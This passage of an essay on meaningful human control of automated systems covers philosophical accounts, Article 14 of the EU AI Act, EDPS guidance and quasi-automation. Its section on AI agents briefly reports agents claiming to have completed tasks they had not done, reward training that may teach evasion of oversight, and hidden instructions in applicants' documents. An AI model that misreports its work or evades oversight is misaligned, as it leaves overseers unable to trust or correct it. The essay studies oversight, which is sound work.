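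The repairs require little technical work. The office could put the payslips on the caseworker's screen and give her 15 minutes. It could also ask employers to report the period that each payment covers, which would prevent the confusing cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that automated cars may need separate lanes if they cannot cope safely with cyclists. To meet the tracing condition, the agency could train the director in the software's known faults and tell her plainly that she is accountable for the refusals.

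The 920 claims that the office pays without reviewing them, however, could already be under meaningful human control. Nobody needs to open the files if officials know how often the software pays people who are not entitled, have decided to accept that rate for the sake of quick payment, and check that it does not change.

Control of this kind does not guarantee a good outcome. A minister might know that the software wrongly refuses hundreds of families and keep it because she wants to spend less. The system would track her reasons, and the refusals would trace back to her, so on this account it would be under meaningful human control. The same is true of an unlawful attack when a commander knowingly chooses a weapon that cannot be used lawfully. The description has a point, although "meaningful" sounds odd here, because a particular person has wronged the families and they know whom to blame.

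### Turning the conditions into a design

Engineers need more precise instructions than "respond to the relevant reasons". In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars whose driver can hand control to a computer, and began to map the people whose reasons bear on the car's behaviour. Such a map might include the driver, who wants to get home, and people outside the car, such as the authority that sets the speed limit. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) aimed to resolve an ambiguity and make the framework easier for designers to apply.

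Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed four properties that a system should have. Its designers should define the morally sensitive situations in which it may operate. The people and software in it should have compatible representations of the task and of each other. Each person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. Finally, the software's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

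The benefits office would probably do badly on all four properties. Nobody has decided whether the software may handle claims from people with several employers. The caseworker thinks the software measures monthly income, but it measures weekly payments. She is responsible for refusals but has no authority over the time limit. No record shows who approved the weekly pay rule. An auditor could quickly check each of these points, which is an improvement on the two original conditions. The hardest part is still a matter of judgement, because somebody has to decide which situations are morally sensitive and how much authority is proportionate.

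### What the control is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects that most discussions of meaningful human control leave out what the control is supposed to achieve, which should be addressed first. She distinguishes five purposes, and each calls for a different institution.

- **Safety and precision.** An organisation should put people wherever tests show that they reduce errors. If a caseworker makes refusals less accurate, this purpose gives no reason to keep her at that stage.
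- **Responsibility and accountability.** There must be a clear answer to who is responsible, and the person concerned needs enough information to form a justified belief about the system. She may work at a different stage from the person who keeps it safe. Even a somewhat arbitrary assignment can serve, provided it is clear.
- **Morality and dignity.** On most accounts of dignity, a human must be the last link before the harm, whatever happens to accuracy.
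- **Democratic engagement and consent.** The people whom the system affects need to understand it well enough to accept it or challenge it. An expert reviewer inside the agency does not give them that.
- **Institutional stability.** Sometimes the purpose is to maintain public trust, and then the appearance of control may be enough.

Davidovic says that organisations do involve humans for the last purpose, reassuring people, and should say so, but does not claim that it is always a good reason. A benefits agency would presumably be reluctant to admit that its caseworkers are there to reassure people. If it had to disclose this, claimants could at least stop relying on caseworkers to find mistakes.

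It is hard for any single account to serve every purpose on her list. Tracking and tracing suit the second purpose best, and they also help with the first because decisions that follow the right reasons will tend to be more accurate. But they do not require a human to be the last link or the cleaner to understand anything. Defenders can add requirements for those purposes, but "meaningful human control" then becomes a label for several separate policies.

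The philosopher Linda Eggert makes a similar division for weapons. She distinguishes three problems that human control is supposed to solve: a weapon may break the laws of war (compliance), wrong its victims by letting a machine decide about their lives (dignity), or leave nobody responsible for their deaths (responsibility). Tracking helps with compliance only if the reasons the system follows are lawful, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account explicitly allows for unlawful ones. The account does little about dignity, since someone who objects to a machine's judgement will hardly be satisfied that an officer understood the machine well. It is strongest on responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can fairly reply that they offered necessary conditions for control and never claimed that control was enough to make a system morally acceptable. But politicians who call for meaningful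 human control often seem to want all three problems solved.

### Whose reasons, and how much response?

The tracking condition requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. In the benefits office, the legislators wanted eligible families to receive help, the finance ministry wants less fraud, and the manager wants a short queue. A strict threshold could track the ministry's reasons very well but the legislators' badly. Whether the office is under meaningful human control therefore depends on a political choice about whose reasons should count, which the theory does not settle.

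Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the underlying values. For cars, they suggest that the traffic rules set by public authorities come first, along with some unwritten conventions that protect road users, and that a driver's private interpretation of the rules may not count. By the same reasoning, the benefits office should follow the statute before the manager. That seems sensible where the statute is clear, but it helps less where the statute balances generosity against preventing fraud. The claimants, who are best placed to complain about that balance, neither design nor deploy the system, so their interests count only if the law or the agency has already taken them up.

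The account requires a system to respond "demonstrably and verifiably", and it sets the standard by what is reasonable for a particular purpose. One way to measure this at the benefits office would be to write 100 pairs of imaginary claims, identical except that one claimant has had a lasting pay rise and the other has had her wages early. Suppose the office refuses 90 of the claims with a pay rise and 85 of the claims with early wages. The difference that ought to decide the matter changes the outcome in only about five cases per 100, so the office hardly tracks it. If the office instead refused 90 and 4, it would track the difference fairly well.

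The test would have to include the caseworkers, who should not know which claims are imaginary, and the agency would have to repeat it whenever the software or the time limit changed. Even then, it would cover only the reasons that somebody thought of testing. Nobody may think of early wages, for example, until the first cleaner complains. The theory also offers no cut-off for an acceptable result. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 90 and 20 is good enough for decisions about people's rent, and the agency has an interest in a lenient cut-off.

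Tracing is easier to check, because an inspector can ask the director what the software does with early wages and see whether she knows. But an agency could appoint an official just to satisfy the condition on paper and let her take the blame when something fails, which would make her what critics call a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that tracing is meant to prevent this, since it requires that she actually be able to avoid the harm. A title and a training certificate would not be enough. This makes the condition hard to meet, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves doubt that military commanders can currently meet it, given how much they would have to know about each weapon. A director with forty software contracts may have the same difficulty.

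### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers deny that automation leaves a troubling gap in responsibility. If they are right, the account loses its original motive.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some harms, but deny that this is new or especially troubling. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they can and no group bears an unfair share of it. Simpson and Müller think the same standard will do for robots. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for software whose behaviour depends on several companies and thousands of users. They also fear that a standard of technical feasibility would let engineers decide what counts as reasonable care.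 Courts once relied heavily on doctors to define medical negligence, but have moved away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. Simpson and Müller's standard could still be right, but they have not worked out what it requires for such software.

Johannes Himmelreich attacks the argument for a responsibility gap more directly. He rejects its assumption that a commander has no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, arguing that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Similarly, an agency director does not predict each refusal, but she decides whether the software runs at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come surprisingly close to this view when they point out that someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, however unpredictable it was. Himmelreich therefore seems to be right against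 Matthias, because unpredictability alone does not excuse a person who knew about it and went ahead.

Daniel Tigard denies the gap on broader grounds. Responsibility covers several practices, such as demanding an answer, criticising someone's character and imposing a penalty, and people adapt these practices to new circumstances. When one does not fit a case, another usually will. His argument usefully corrects the idea that a single missing culprit threatens society's whole moral framework, but he comes close to restating the four gaps in more optimistic terms. If the cleaner can demand an explanation from the director but the director cannot give one, the practice has failed her even though it exists.

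The objections are weaker against the case in which knowledge and responsibility lie with different people. The director did not knowingly run a risk, because nobody told her about the weekly pay rule. Critics can say that she should have asked, and often they will be right. If she did ask and the supplier misled her, the supplier is to blame. A responsibility gap remains only where everyone asked reasonable questions, gave honest answers and still misunderstood each other. Such cases may be quite rare, and Matthias's ever-widening gap looks exaggerated. This weakens the case for the tracing condition less than it seems to, because the condition is also meant to ensure that somebody can prevent the harm. For the cleaner, having her rent paid matters more than learning a year later that the director ought to have known.

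## The case for oversight by design and legal duty

Many European regulators and researchers believe that a person can supervise software well if it is designed for supervision and the organisation using it chooses, trains and supports the supervisor. They accept that a caseworker with five minutes to review a score achieves little. But the law can change what caseworkers see, how long they have and how they are trained, so they favour legal duties for both the firm that builds a system and the organisation that uses it. These duties benefit claimants even if they never complain.

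### From ethics guidelines to law

The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 ethics guidelines list human agency and oversight as their first requirement. The group uses "agency" to mean that people can make informed choices about the AI systems they use or that affect them. It uses "oversight" to mean that people can keep a system from undermining their autonomy or doing other harm. The group did not ask for a person to be involved in every decision, because it considered that impossible or undesirable in many cases. It suggested that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

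The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and also design them for human oversight, so good test results cannot replace oversight. The oversight can be lighter where the risk and the system's autonomy are lower. Relying on test results instead of supervisors makes sense for a machine that sorts parcels, but it is less reassuring for housing claims, where an agency might cite good results as a reason to do without supervisors.

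### The five abilities in Article 14

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. They can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Providers therefore cannot rely on human oversight to make up for a badly built system.

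Suppose a supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 60 warehouse jobs. It buys AI software that scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter oversees the software. The article lists what she must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

She must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. If the firm trained it on data about office staff, she needs to know that before she uses it to hire forklift drivers. She also needs figures for whole batches, because she cannot tell from a single application that the share of women on the shortlist has halved since the last update.

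The person overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when it is wrong. This wording sets a modest requirement, since a person can know that she trusts scores too much and still do so. On a narrow reading, a warning at the top of the screen might satisfy it, but recruiters would probably stop noticing the warning within a week, and the oversight would then hardly be effective.

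Interpreting the output correctly is a separate ability. A score of 62 could mean that the applicant has a 62% chance of staying for a year, or that her CV is more like those of current staff than 62% of CVs are. A recruiter who confuses the two might reject a good applicant for being unusual.

The recruiter must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the software, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In practice, she can reverse a rejection only for a limited time. She can withdraw the email the next morning, but not once all 60 jobs are filled.

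Finally, the recruiter must be able to interrupt the software with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A factory robot is usually safe when its arm stops moving, but a safe state is less obvious for hiring software. If she stops it with 900 applications unread and the vacancy closes on Friday, those applicants may lose their chance, so the firm has to plan for the backlog.

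These are all abilities, and nothing in Article 14 obliges the recruiter to use them. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested an early draft against the problems of public services, similarly found that the draft put little emphasis on the responsibilities of overseers themselves. The final law mostly leaves those responsibilities to the deployer.

### Two people for every match

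Paragraph 5 of *Article 14* sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of a second person depends on that separation. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 100. If the second checker sees her colleague's approval and goes along with it, the rate stays at one in ten. The true rate will often lie between these figures, because a face that closely resembles the suspect's will mislead both checkers.

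The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of this technology. If legislators use the exception widely, the Act's strictest oversight rule may apply mainly where less is at stake.

### Who does what for a hiring tool

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies software that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk. The software firm therefore has duties under Article 14 and related provisions, and the supermarket chain has duties as a deployer under Article 26.

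| Matter | Software firm (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the software's limits | Explains them in the instructions, including differences in performance between groups | Assigns recruiters with the necessary competence and training |
| Reading the scores | Designs a screen that helps recruiters interpret scores and stay aware of automation bias | Uses the software as the instructions direct |
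| Overruling a score | Builds the control | Gives recruiters the authority to use it |
| Stopping the software | Builds the stop function and a safe state | Monitors the software, and suspends it if a serious risk appears |
| Records | Builds automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Applicants | Gives the chain the information it needs | Tells applicants about the software, and explains its role in a decision if they are entitled to ask |

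Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the duties in the right-hand column are too weak. They read the Act as requiring the provider to design or specify oversight measures, but giving the deployer no clear duty to implement complex ones. Apart from assigning competent people, the deployer need only observe passively and suspend the system when a risk arises. They find this hard to justify because the deployer is closest to what the system does in the world. A private employer also need not carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of many public bodies.

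The gap may be smaller than they suggest. The chain must follow the supplier's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. If those measures include having recruiters read 50 rejected applications a week, a chain that skips this breaks the rules. But the strength of the employer's duty then depends on what the supplier writes, and a supplier competing for customers has little reason to write demanding instructions.

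### Dates and missing standards

The postponed oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

By then, providers should have a technical standard to follow. The Act does not specify how much time a recruiter needs or how many errors she must catch for oversight to be effective. A company that follows a European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 it was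 still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, with completion targeted for the last quarter of the year.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most members of the committee drafting the standards come from industry. Researchers and civil society groups are allowed to take part, but often lack the money or do not know that they can. People from companies that sell these systems may therefore have considerable influence over what "effective" means in practice.

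The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. The Commission's AI Office had published no specific guidance on AI agents (discussed below) by early 2026, and its help desk called its views on them "only preliminary". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guideline on Article 14. Spanish companies can use it, but it cannot settle what the article means in other member states.

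### Twelve assumptions about the overseer

*TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in September 2025, explains how oversight can fail even when someone formally has the power to intervene. It rejects twelve common assumptions and covers rule-based software as well as AI, but offers no legal interpretation.

Two of the assumptions organisations make concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers had in mind, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. But even when software registers great uncertainty, it does not hand over a case unless somebody has built it to do so. The paper suggests that benefits software should alert a caseworker when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. Such an alert might have protected the cleaner whose two wages arrived in the same week.

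Seven concern how people and software work together. The paper argues that a score can influence a person's judgement, that human supervision does not stop a decision from being automated, and that a human and a machine together do not generally do better than either alone. It also doubts whether overseers have real authority to disagree or a practical way to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

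Explanations do not always help. In one experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. It is also dangerous to assume that human oversight can make up for a bad system, because an organisation that counts on its staff to catch errors may test the software less.

The remaining three are that overseers know what to do, can do it and want to do it. On ability, the paper cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. On motivation, the problem is often the employer's targets, since staff with a quota of cases to close have little reason to look for mistakes.

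The paper's examples are mostly cases in which oversight failed, so they show that the assumptions can be false but not how often they are. That is still enough to undermine a law that relies on any of them without evidence. An agency that wants to rely on one of these assumptions should have to show that it is true in its own offices.

### Time, screens and planted errors

The EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers stable contracts, fair pay, healthy hours and enough time for each review. Overseers must be able to overrule the system without fearing for their jobs. Their training should include real cases in which the system was wrong, since research suggests that seeing failures reduces automation bias. They should also know which mistakes matter most. A recruiter might be told that wrongly rejecting an applicant is worse than interviewing an unsuitable one, because the rejected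 applicant is never seen again, while the interview takes only half an hour.

The interface should give the overseer control early enough for her to think, without overloading her with information. Even the colour of a result on screen can encourage hasty approval. Where time allows, the overseer can record her own decision before seeing the machine's. For high-stakes decisions, the paper favours models simple enough for a person to read and treats tools that explain complex models as an imperfect substitute.

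The operator needs expertise in both the subject and the software, so someone who oversees a system that reads medical scans should know radiology. The operator also needs what the paper calls "fitting intentions", meaning that she tries to prevent harm and unfairness. A law can hardly require such intentions, but employers can avoid punishing operators who act on them.

The paper recommends checking the overseers through regular external audits of how often they agree with the system, and through planned exercises to keep them alert. For example, airport scanners insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns immediately whether she missed one. The supermarket chain could add ten strong applications with low scores to the rejections and count how many its recruiter reinstates.

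Organisations that make very many decisions can review a sample, but according to the paper this comes too late for people already harmed and does nothing for those outside the sample. A sample can also miss the problem altogether. Suppose the chain rejects 2,000 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and the recruiter rereads 100 rejections at random. On average she will see one of the 20, and more than a third of the time she will see none.

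This oversight takes time, which the buyer usually hoped to save. Reading all 3,000 applications at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. The chain will therefore want the least oversight the law allows. The EDPS also thinks that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, are so flawed that organisations should reject them outright, because supervising them would only make them look respectable.

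### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a person who approves every decision may not be overseeing anything. They distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role, comparing a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch.

On an older scale of automation, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a person approves, while at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting on it. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, rather than the one more step towards autonomy that it is on the scale, because if she does not respond, the decision is blocked at level 5 but goes through at level 6.

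They then define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor a process and intervene when necessary, to substantially reduce the risks from AI. This overseer is on the loop. By contrast, the caseworker who handles the 80 flagged claims has to approve each refusal before it goes out. She could click all day without noticing that the software treats early wages as higher wages. A supervisor who approves no claims but tracks refusals by occupation might notice it within a month.

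For the same reason, Baum and Laux think good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. A person can meet a requirement to be present by doing very little.

Baum and Laux's claim that oversight always means being on the loop fits the AI Act less well. The Act's article on human oversight includes the two-person check on biometric matches, which is a gate because nobody may act until both people have confirmed the match. A recruiter who decides on each application can also disregard a score, which is one of the five abilities. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so these examples do not contradict them. Their weaker claim, that approving cases does not by itself amount to overseeing the system, is more useful.

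One person can fill both roles, and in a small office she may have to. But she is then checking a process she is part of, and may lack the distance to see its faults. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern, and designing the software to flag where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark. Independence can also fade slowly. A recruiter who has learned from five years of scores what a good applicant looks like may judge each case sincerely and still reproduce the software's assessments.

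### Agents that act without asking

AI agents make this harder. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human involvement, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. The hiring agents that Nannini and colleagues describe can screen CVs, question candidates by chat, book interviews and draft rejections.

Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at the offices of the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No single output explains these losses, so checking outputs one at a time might not have prevented them.

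They conclude that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. An overseer has to follow the system's behaviour in real time, but agents may act faster than she can read, and several may work together. Automatic emergency stops work only for dangers somebody has foreseen. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once a rejected applicant has accepted another job. The firm that sells the agent may also lack the necessary information, because it often builds on another company's model, and the Act does not require that company to disclose enough. Asking a person to approve every step of an agent's work would remove most of the reason for using one.

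Nannini and colleagues are more confident that the Act covers agents, though it never defines "agent". They think compliance is the difficult part, because an agent's behaviour can drift during use as it accumulates memories and adapts to feedback, and training by reward may teach it to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift.

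The disagreement is about whether to change the law or the product. If no one can follow what a hiring agent does or stop it, that is a reason to doubt that Article 14 suits agents, but also a reason not to use the agent for hiring. A new product's failure to meet a safety rule does not make the rule bad. Gardhouse and colleagues have the stronger argument where the rule gives no guidance on what a compliant agent would look like.

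Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb that partly fills this gap. As Nannini and colleagues report it, no agent should do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. A hiring agent reads documents from strangers, who can hide instructions in them, handles personal data and may reject people. Having a recruiter send the rejections could remove the last element. But if she sends 2,000 of them without reading the files, she is still only passing on the agent's decisions.

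### Deciding in advance what the agent may do

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. The person who delegates the work, whom they call the principal, first writes a "normative agenda". It states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when no rule settles the matter, and when it must return control to a person. The agent works within these terms, and the principal then inspects what it did, revises the agenda and starts the next round.

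In the main example, an agent manages the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. It declines some meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar or a peripheral topic. But over a week, most of the refusals fall on students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares a great deal about supervising students but had never written this down. She could not have seen the problem from any single refusal, but she sees it when she reads the whole week's record, and she can then add the missing priority.

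A hiring agent could go wrong in the same way by rejecting people with gaps in their CVs, many of whom had been caring for children. An agenda might let it book interviews but not send rejections, specify how it should treat career breaks, and require it to stop if it turns down one group of applicants far more often than others. The recruiter would review the pattern of results every week.

For this to work, the agenda must express reasons as well as fixed rules, a person must be able to read the records, and revisions must reliably take effect before the next inspection. Baum and colleagues match these demands to four of the five abilities in Article 14: understanding, interpreting, overriding and stopping. They match none to the fifth, which concerns automation bias. This omission is significant because the principal will rely partly on the agent's own justifications for its actions, and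 Baum and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed.

They accept that current agents probably do not meet their demands. They argue that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, organisations should postpone using them. They leave open whether using them anyway would also break the law, since Article 14's requirements vary with the risk, autonomy and context.

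### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues also change what responsibility means by separating blame from answerability, the obligation to give reasons when those affected ask for them. The professor did not foresee the harm to her students, which on many accounts would excuse her from responsibility. Under this proposal, a student who lost his supervision can still demand an explanation. The professor may justify the refusals, or admit they were wrong but show that she could not reasonably have known. If she can do neither, she is open to blame.

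They call this answerability strict because it applies even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Maximilian Kiener, one of the four authors, replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. This reply is plausible if she chose to delegate and wrote the terms, but less so if she has just inherited the agent from her predecessor.

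The company that supplied the agent may be answerable too, for example if the agent ignored a clear instruction. Each party owes a full explanation, and neither can reduce what it owes by pointing to the other. Baum and colleagues therefore expect too many answerable people, whereas others fear a gap in responsibility. They do not try to settle the separate question of who pays compensation.

They acknowledge that an organisation could follow the procedure only for show, with a well-written agenda and a weekly inspection that nobody takes seriously. They also admit that the work is demanding and will fail if the principal has no support. More fundamentally, they have worked out the account only for a single person supervising agents. They say it needs further work before it can cover an institution as principal, and the deployers that Article 26 mainly concerns are employers, banks and public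 agencies. At the supermarket chain, a director might decide to buy the agent, a lawyer might write most of the agenda, and the recruiter might inspect the results on Friday afternoons. If the chain names the recruiter as the principal, she will have to answer for the agent even though others chose it and wrote most of its terms.

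## The case that a human in the loop hides who decides

Sceptics argue that human oversight usually puts people in the position of a recruiter who must answer for an agent that others chose. They say the human in the loop often has little influence on a decision but makes it look as though a person took it. The organisation may then escape the rules on automated decisions, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have questioned. Requiring human oversight can therefore leave people worse off than not requiring it.

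### Quasi-automation

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes a process as quasi-automated when it is essentially automated and a person only rubber-stamps the output. He worries that some laws, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, protect people only against purely automated decisions. Organisations can easily escape these laws if adding a person who approves everything is enough. Wagner does not object to human judgement itself, and the Council of Europe's 2018 study, which he wrote, stated that organisations cannot automate discretion.

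One of Wagner's three cases is the self-driving car. When he was writing, the law typically still required a human driver who could take over in an emergency. Studies he cites found that a driver needs about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 280 metres in 10 seconds. The driver is usually an amateur with no training in taking over. She also cannot easily predict the car's mistakes, since cars tend to fail by misidentifying objects, unlike people, who tend to lose concentration. Wagner concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable if there is an accident.

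Some researchers proposed an "ethical knob" that would let the driver set how much the car should favour her over other people. Wagner grants that this would make her control better match her liability, but it would still leave her liable.

Police at borders use software to analyse passenger name records, the data that airlines hold on each booking, together with other information such as social media posts. The software estimates how likely each passenger is to belong to a group of criminals, and officers choose the threshold for a search. An officer can in theory ignore the result, but Wagner thinks officers will hardly ever do so, partly because the police use each search to test and adjust the software. He reports that officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable rule makes the developers liable.

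Wagner's evidence here is thinner, since he relies partly on conversations with people who know these systems. He takes his time figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, which found that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That average covers all travellers, and Wagner infers that guards have little longer for those the software flags. He may be wrong, because an officer who spends 12 seconds on most people could well spend ten minutes on a suspect. Searching a flagged passenger is also a check on the software, although it comes too late to spare an innocent passenger the search. The Court of Justice ruled on this kind of profiling in 2022, three years after Wagner's article.

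Facebook's content moderators fit Wagner's definition best. An algorithm chooses what they see, based on how many users complained, what they complained about, how urgent the matter seems, whether the press has noticed and whether a police officer or judge is asking. The moderators typically have a few seconds for each item, and another algorithm checks their answers for consistency. Wagner reports that poorly paid moderators in the Philippines dealt with thousands of cases a day. A moderator handling 3,000 cases in an eight-hour shift without breaks would have less than ten seconds for each.

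He accepts that moderators may do work that software cannot yet do, but suggests that part of their purpose is to make it look as though people are in charge. He has no direct evidence of Facebook's motives. Whatever they were, the impression exists, and a user whose post disappears may wrongly assume that somebody thought about it.

The driver's problem is different from the moderator's, because the driver approves nothing. She is on the loop, which means the car keeps driving unless she intervenes. Stricter approval rules would not help her. She needs more warning, or a car that can stop safely by itself.

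### Seven signs of a rubber stamp

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to the caseworker in the benefits office, with a few details added.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | The caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has little time for the task | She has five minutes for each flagged claim |
| Qualification | She is poorly qualified for the task | She knows benefits law, but wrongly thinks the software compares several months of income |
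| Liability | She carries heavy legal liability if the system fails | She would probably pay nothing |
| Support | She gets little help with demanding work | She has nobody to consult about a difficult claim |
| Adaptation | She adapts to the system more than it adapts to her | She must give a written reason to clear a claim, but not to refuse it |
| Information | She cannot see everything relevant | She sees a score and no payslips |
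| Agency | She lacks the authority to change the result, or rarely uses it | She may clear any claim, but clears about two of the 80 each month |

The caseworker looks like a rubber stamp on most of these criteria, though not on liability. Wagner does not say how many criteria must be met or which matter most. The caseworker's lack of information is arguably decisive, since without payslips she would have no basis for disagreeing with the score even if she had an hour to review it.

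A reviewer's low rate of disagreement with the automated scores is hard to interpret, because the scores may usually be right. The agency could also raise the rate by telling her to clear ten claims a month, whether or not they deserve it. The rate means little unless somebody also checks which claims she cleared.

Liability is also an odd criterion because surgeons carry heavy liability, and nobody thinks they rubber-stamp operations. The warning sign is liability that exceeds a person's power to change the outcome. Wagner makes a similar point later in the article, arguing that people with little agency should not bear much liability.

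### Blaming either the human or the machine

Wagner also objects to binary liability, his term for the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault, which he links to a social need to blame someone. On this assumption, once a caseworker clicks to approve an automated refusal, it counts as her decision. Nobody then has a reason to examine the software, so it keeps making the same mistake.

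He wants lawmakers to extend the rules for full automation to quasi-automation, so that organisations can no longer use employees as a shield. An organisation would have to give its employees enough time, training and information, or admit that its decisions were automated.

His model is aviation, where a 2014 EU regulation on reporting incidents calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff escape punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under such a rule, the caseworker could report, without fearing for her job, that she had refused a cleaner because of an early payday, and the agency might then find the fault after one case instead of fifty.

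Wagner sometimes writes as though the technology should share the responsibility, but software cannot deserve blame, and neither could the European Parliament's "electronic persons". His argument is more convincing as a demand that investigators examine the software and the agency as well as the caseworker.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how an operator can be blamed for a system she had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology by letting the blame fall on the nearest human operator. Elish also writes that such operators tend to become "liability sponges".

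One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot could not work without them. Control passed to the pilots, without the usual protection against a stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot should then lower the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it.

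The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to notice. The pilots could not feel each other's movements on the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose, the correct response, brought the warning back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

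French investigators listed the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish objects that the usual story leaves out the people who gave the crew an almost impossible task, though she does not deny that the crew made mistakes. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes, and then had to rescue one by hand. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

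Elish acknowledges that operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident.

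A wrong refusal of housing support is rarely an event of that kind. It is discovered slowly, if at all, so by Elish's reasoning the caseworker may be safer from public blame than a pilot. Elish was also writing about perceptions of blame, particularly in the United States, not about legal liability. Her cases are therefore weak evidence of how a European court would treat the caseworker.

### Forty-one policies

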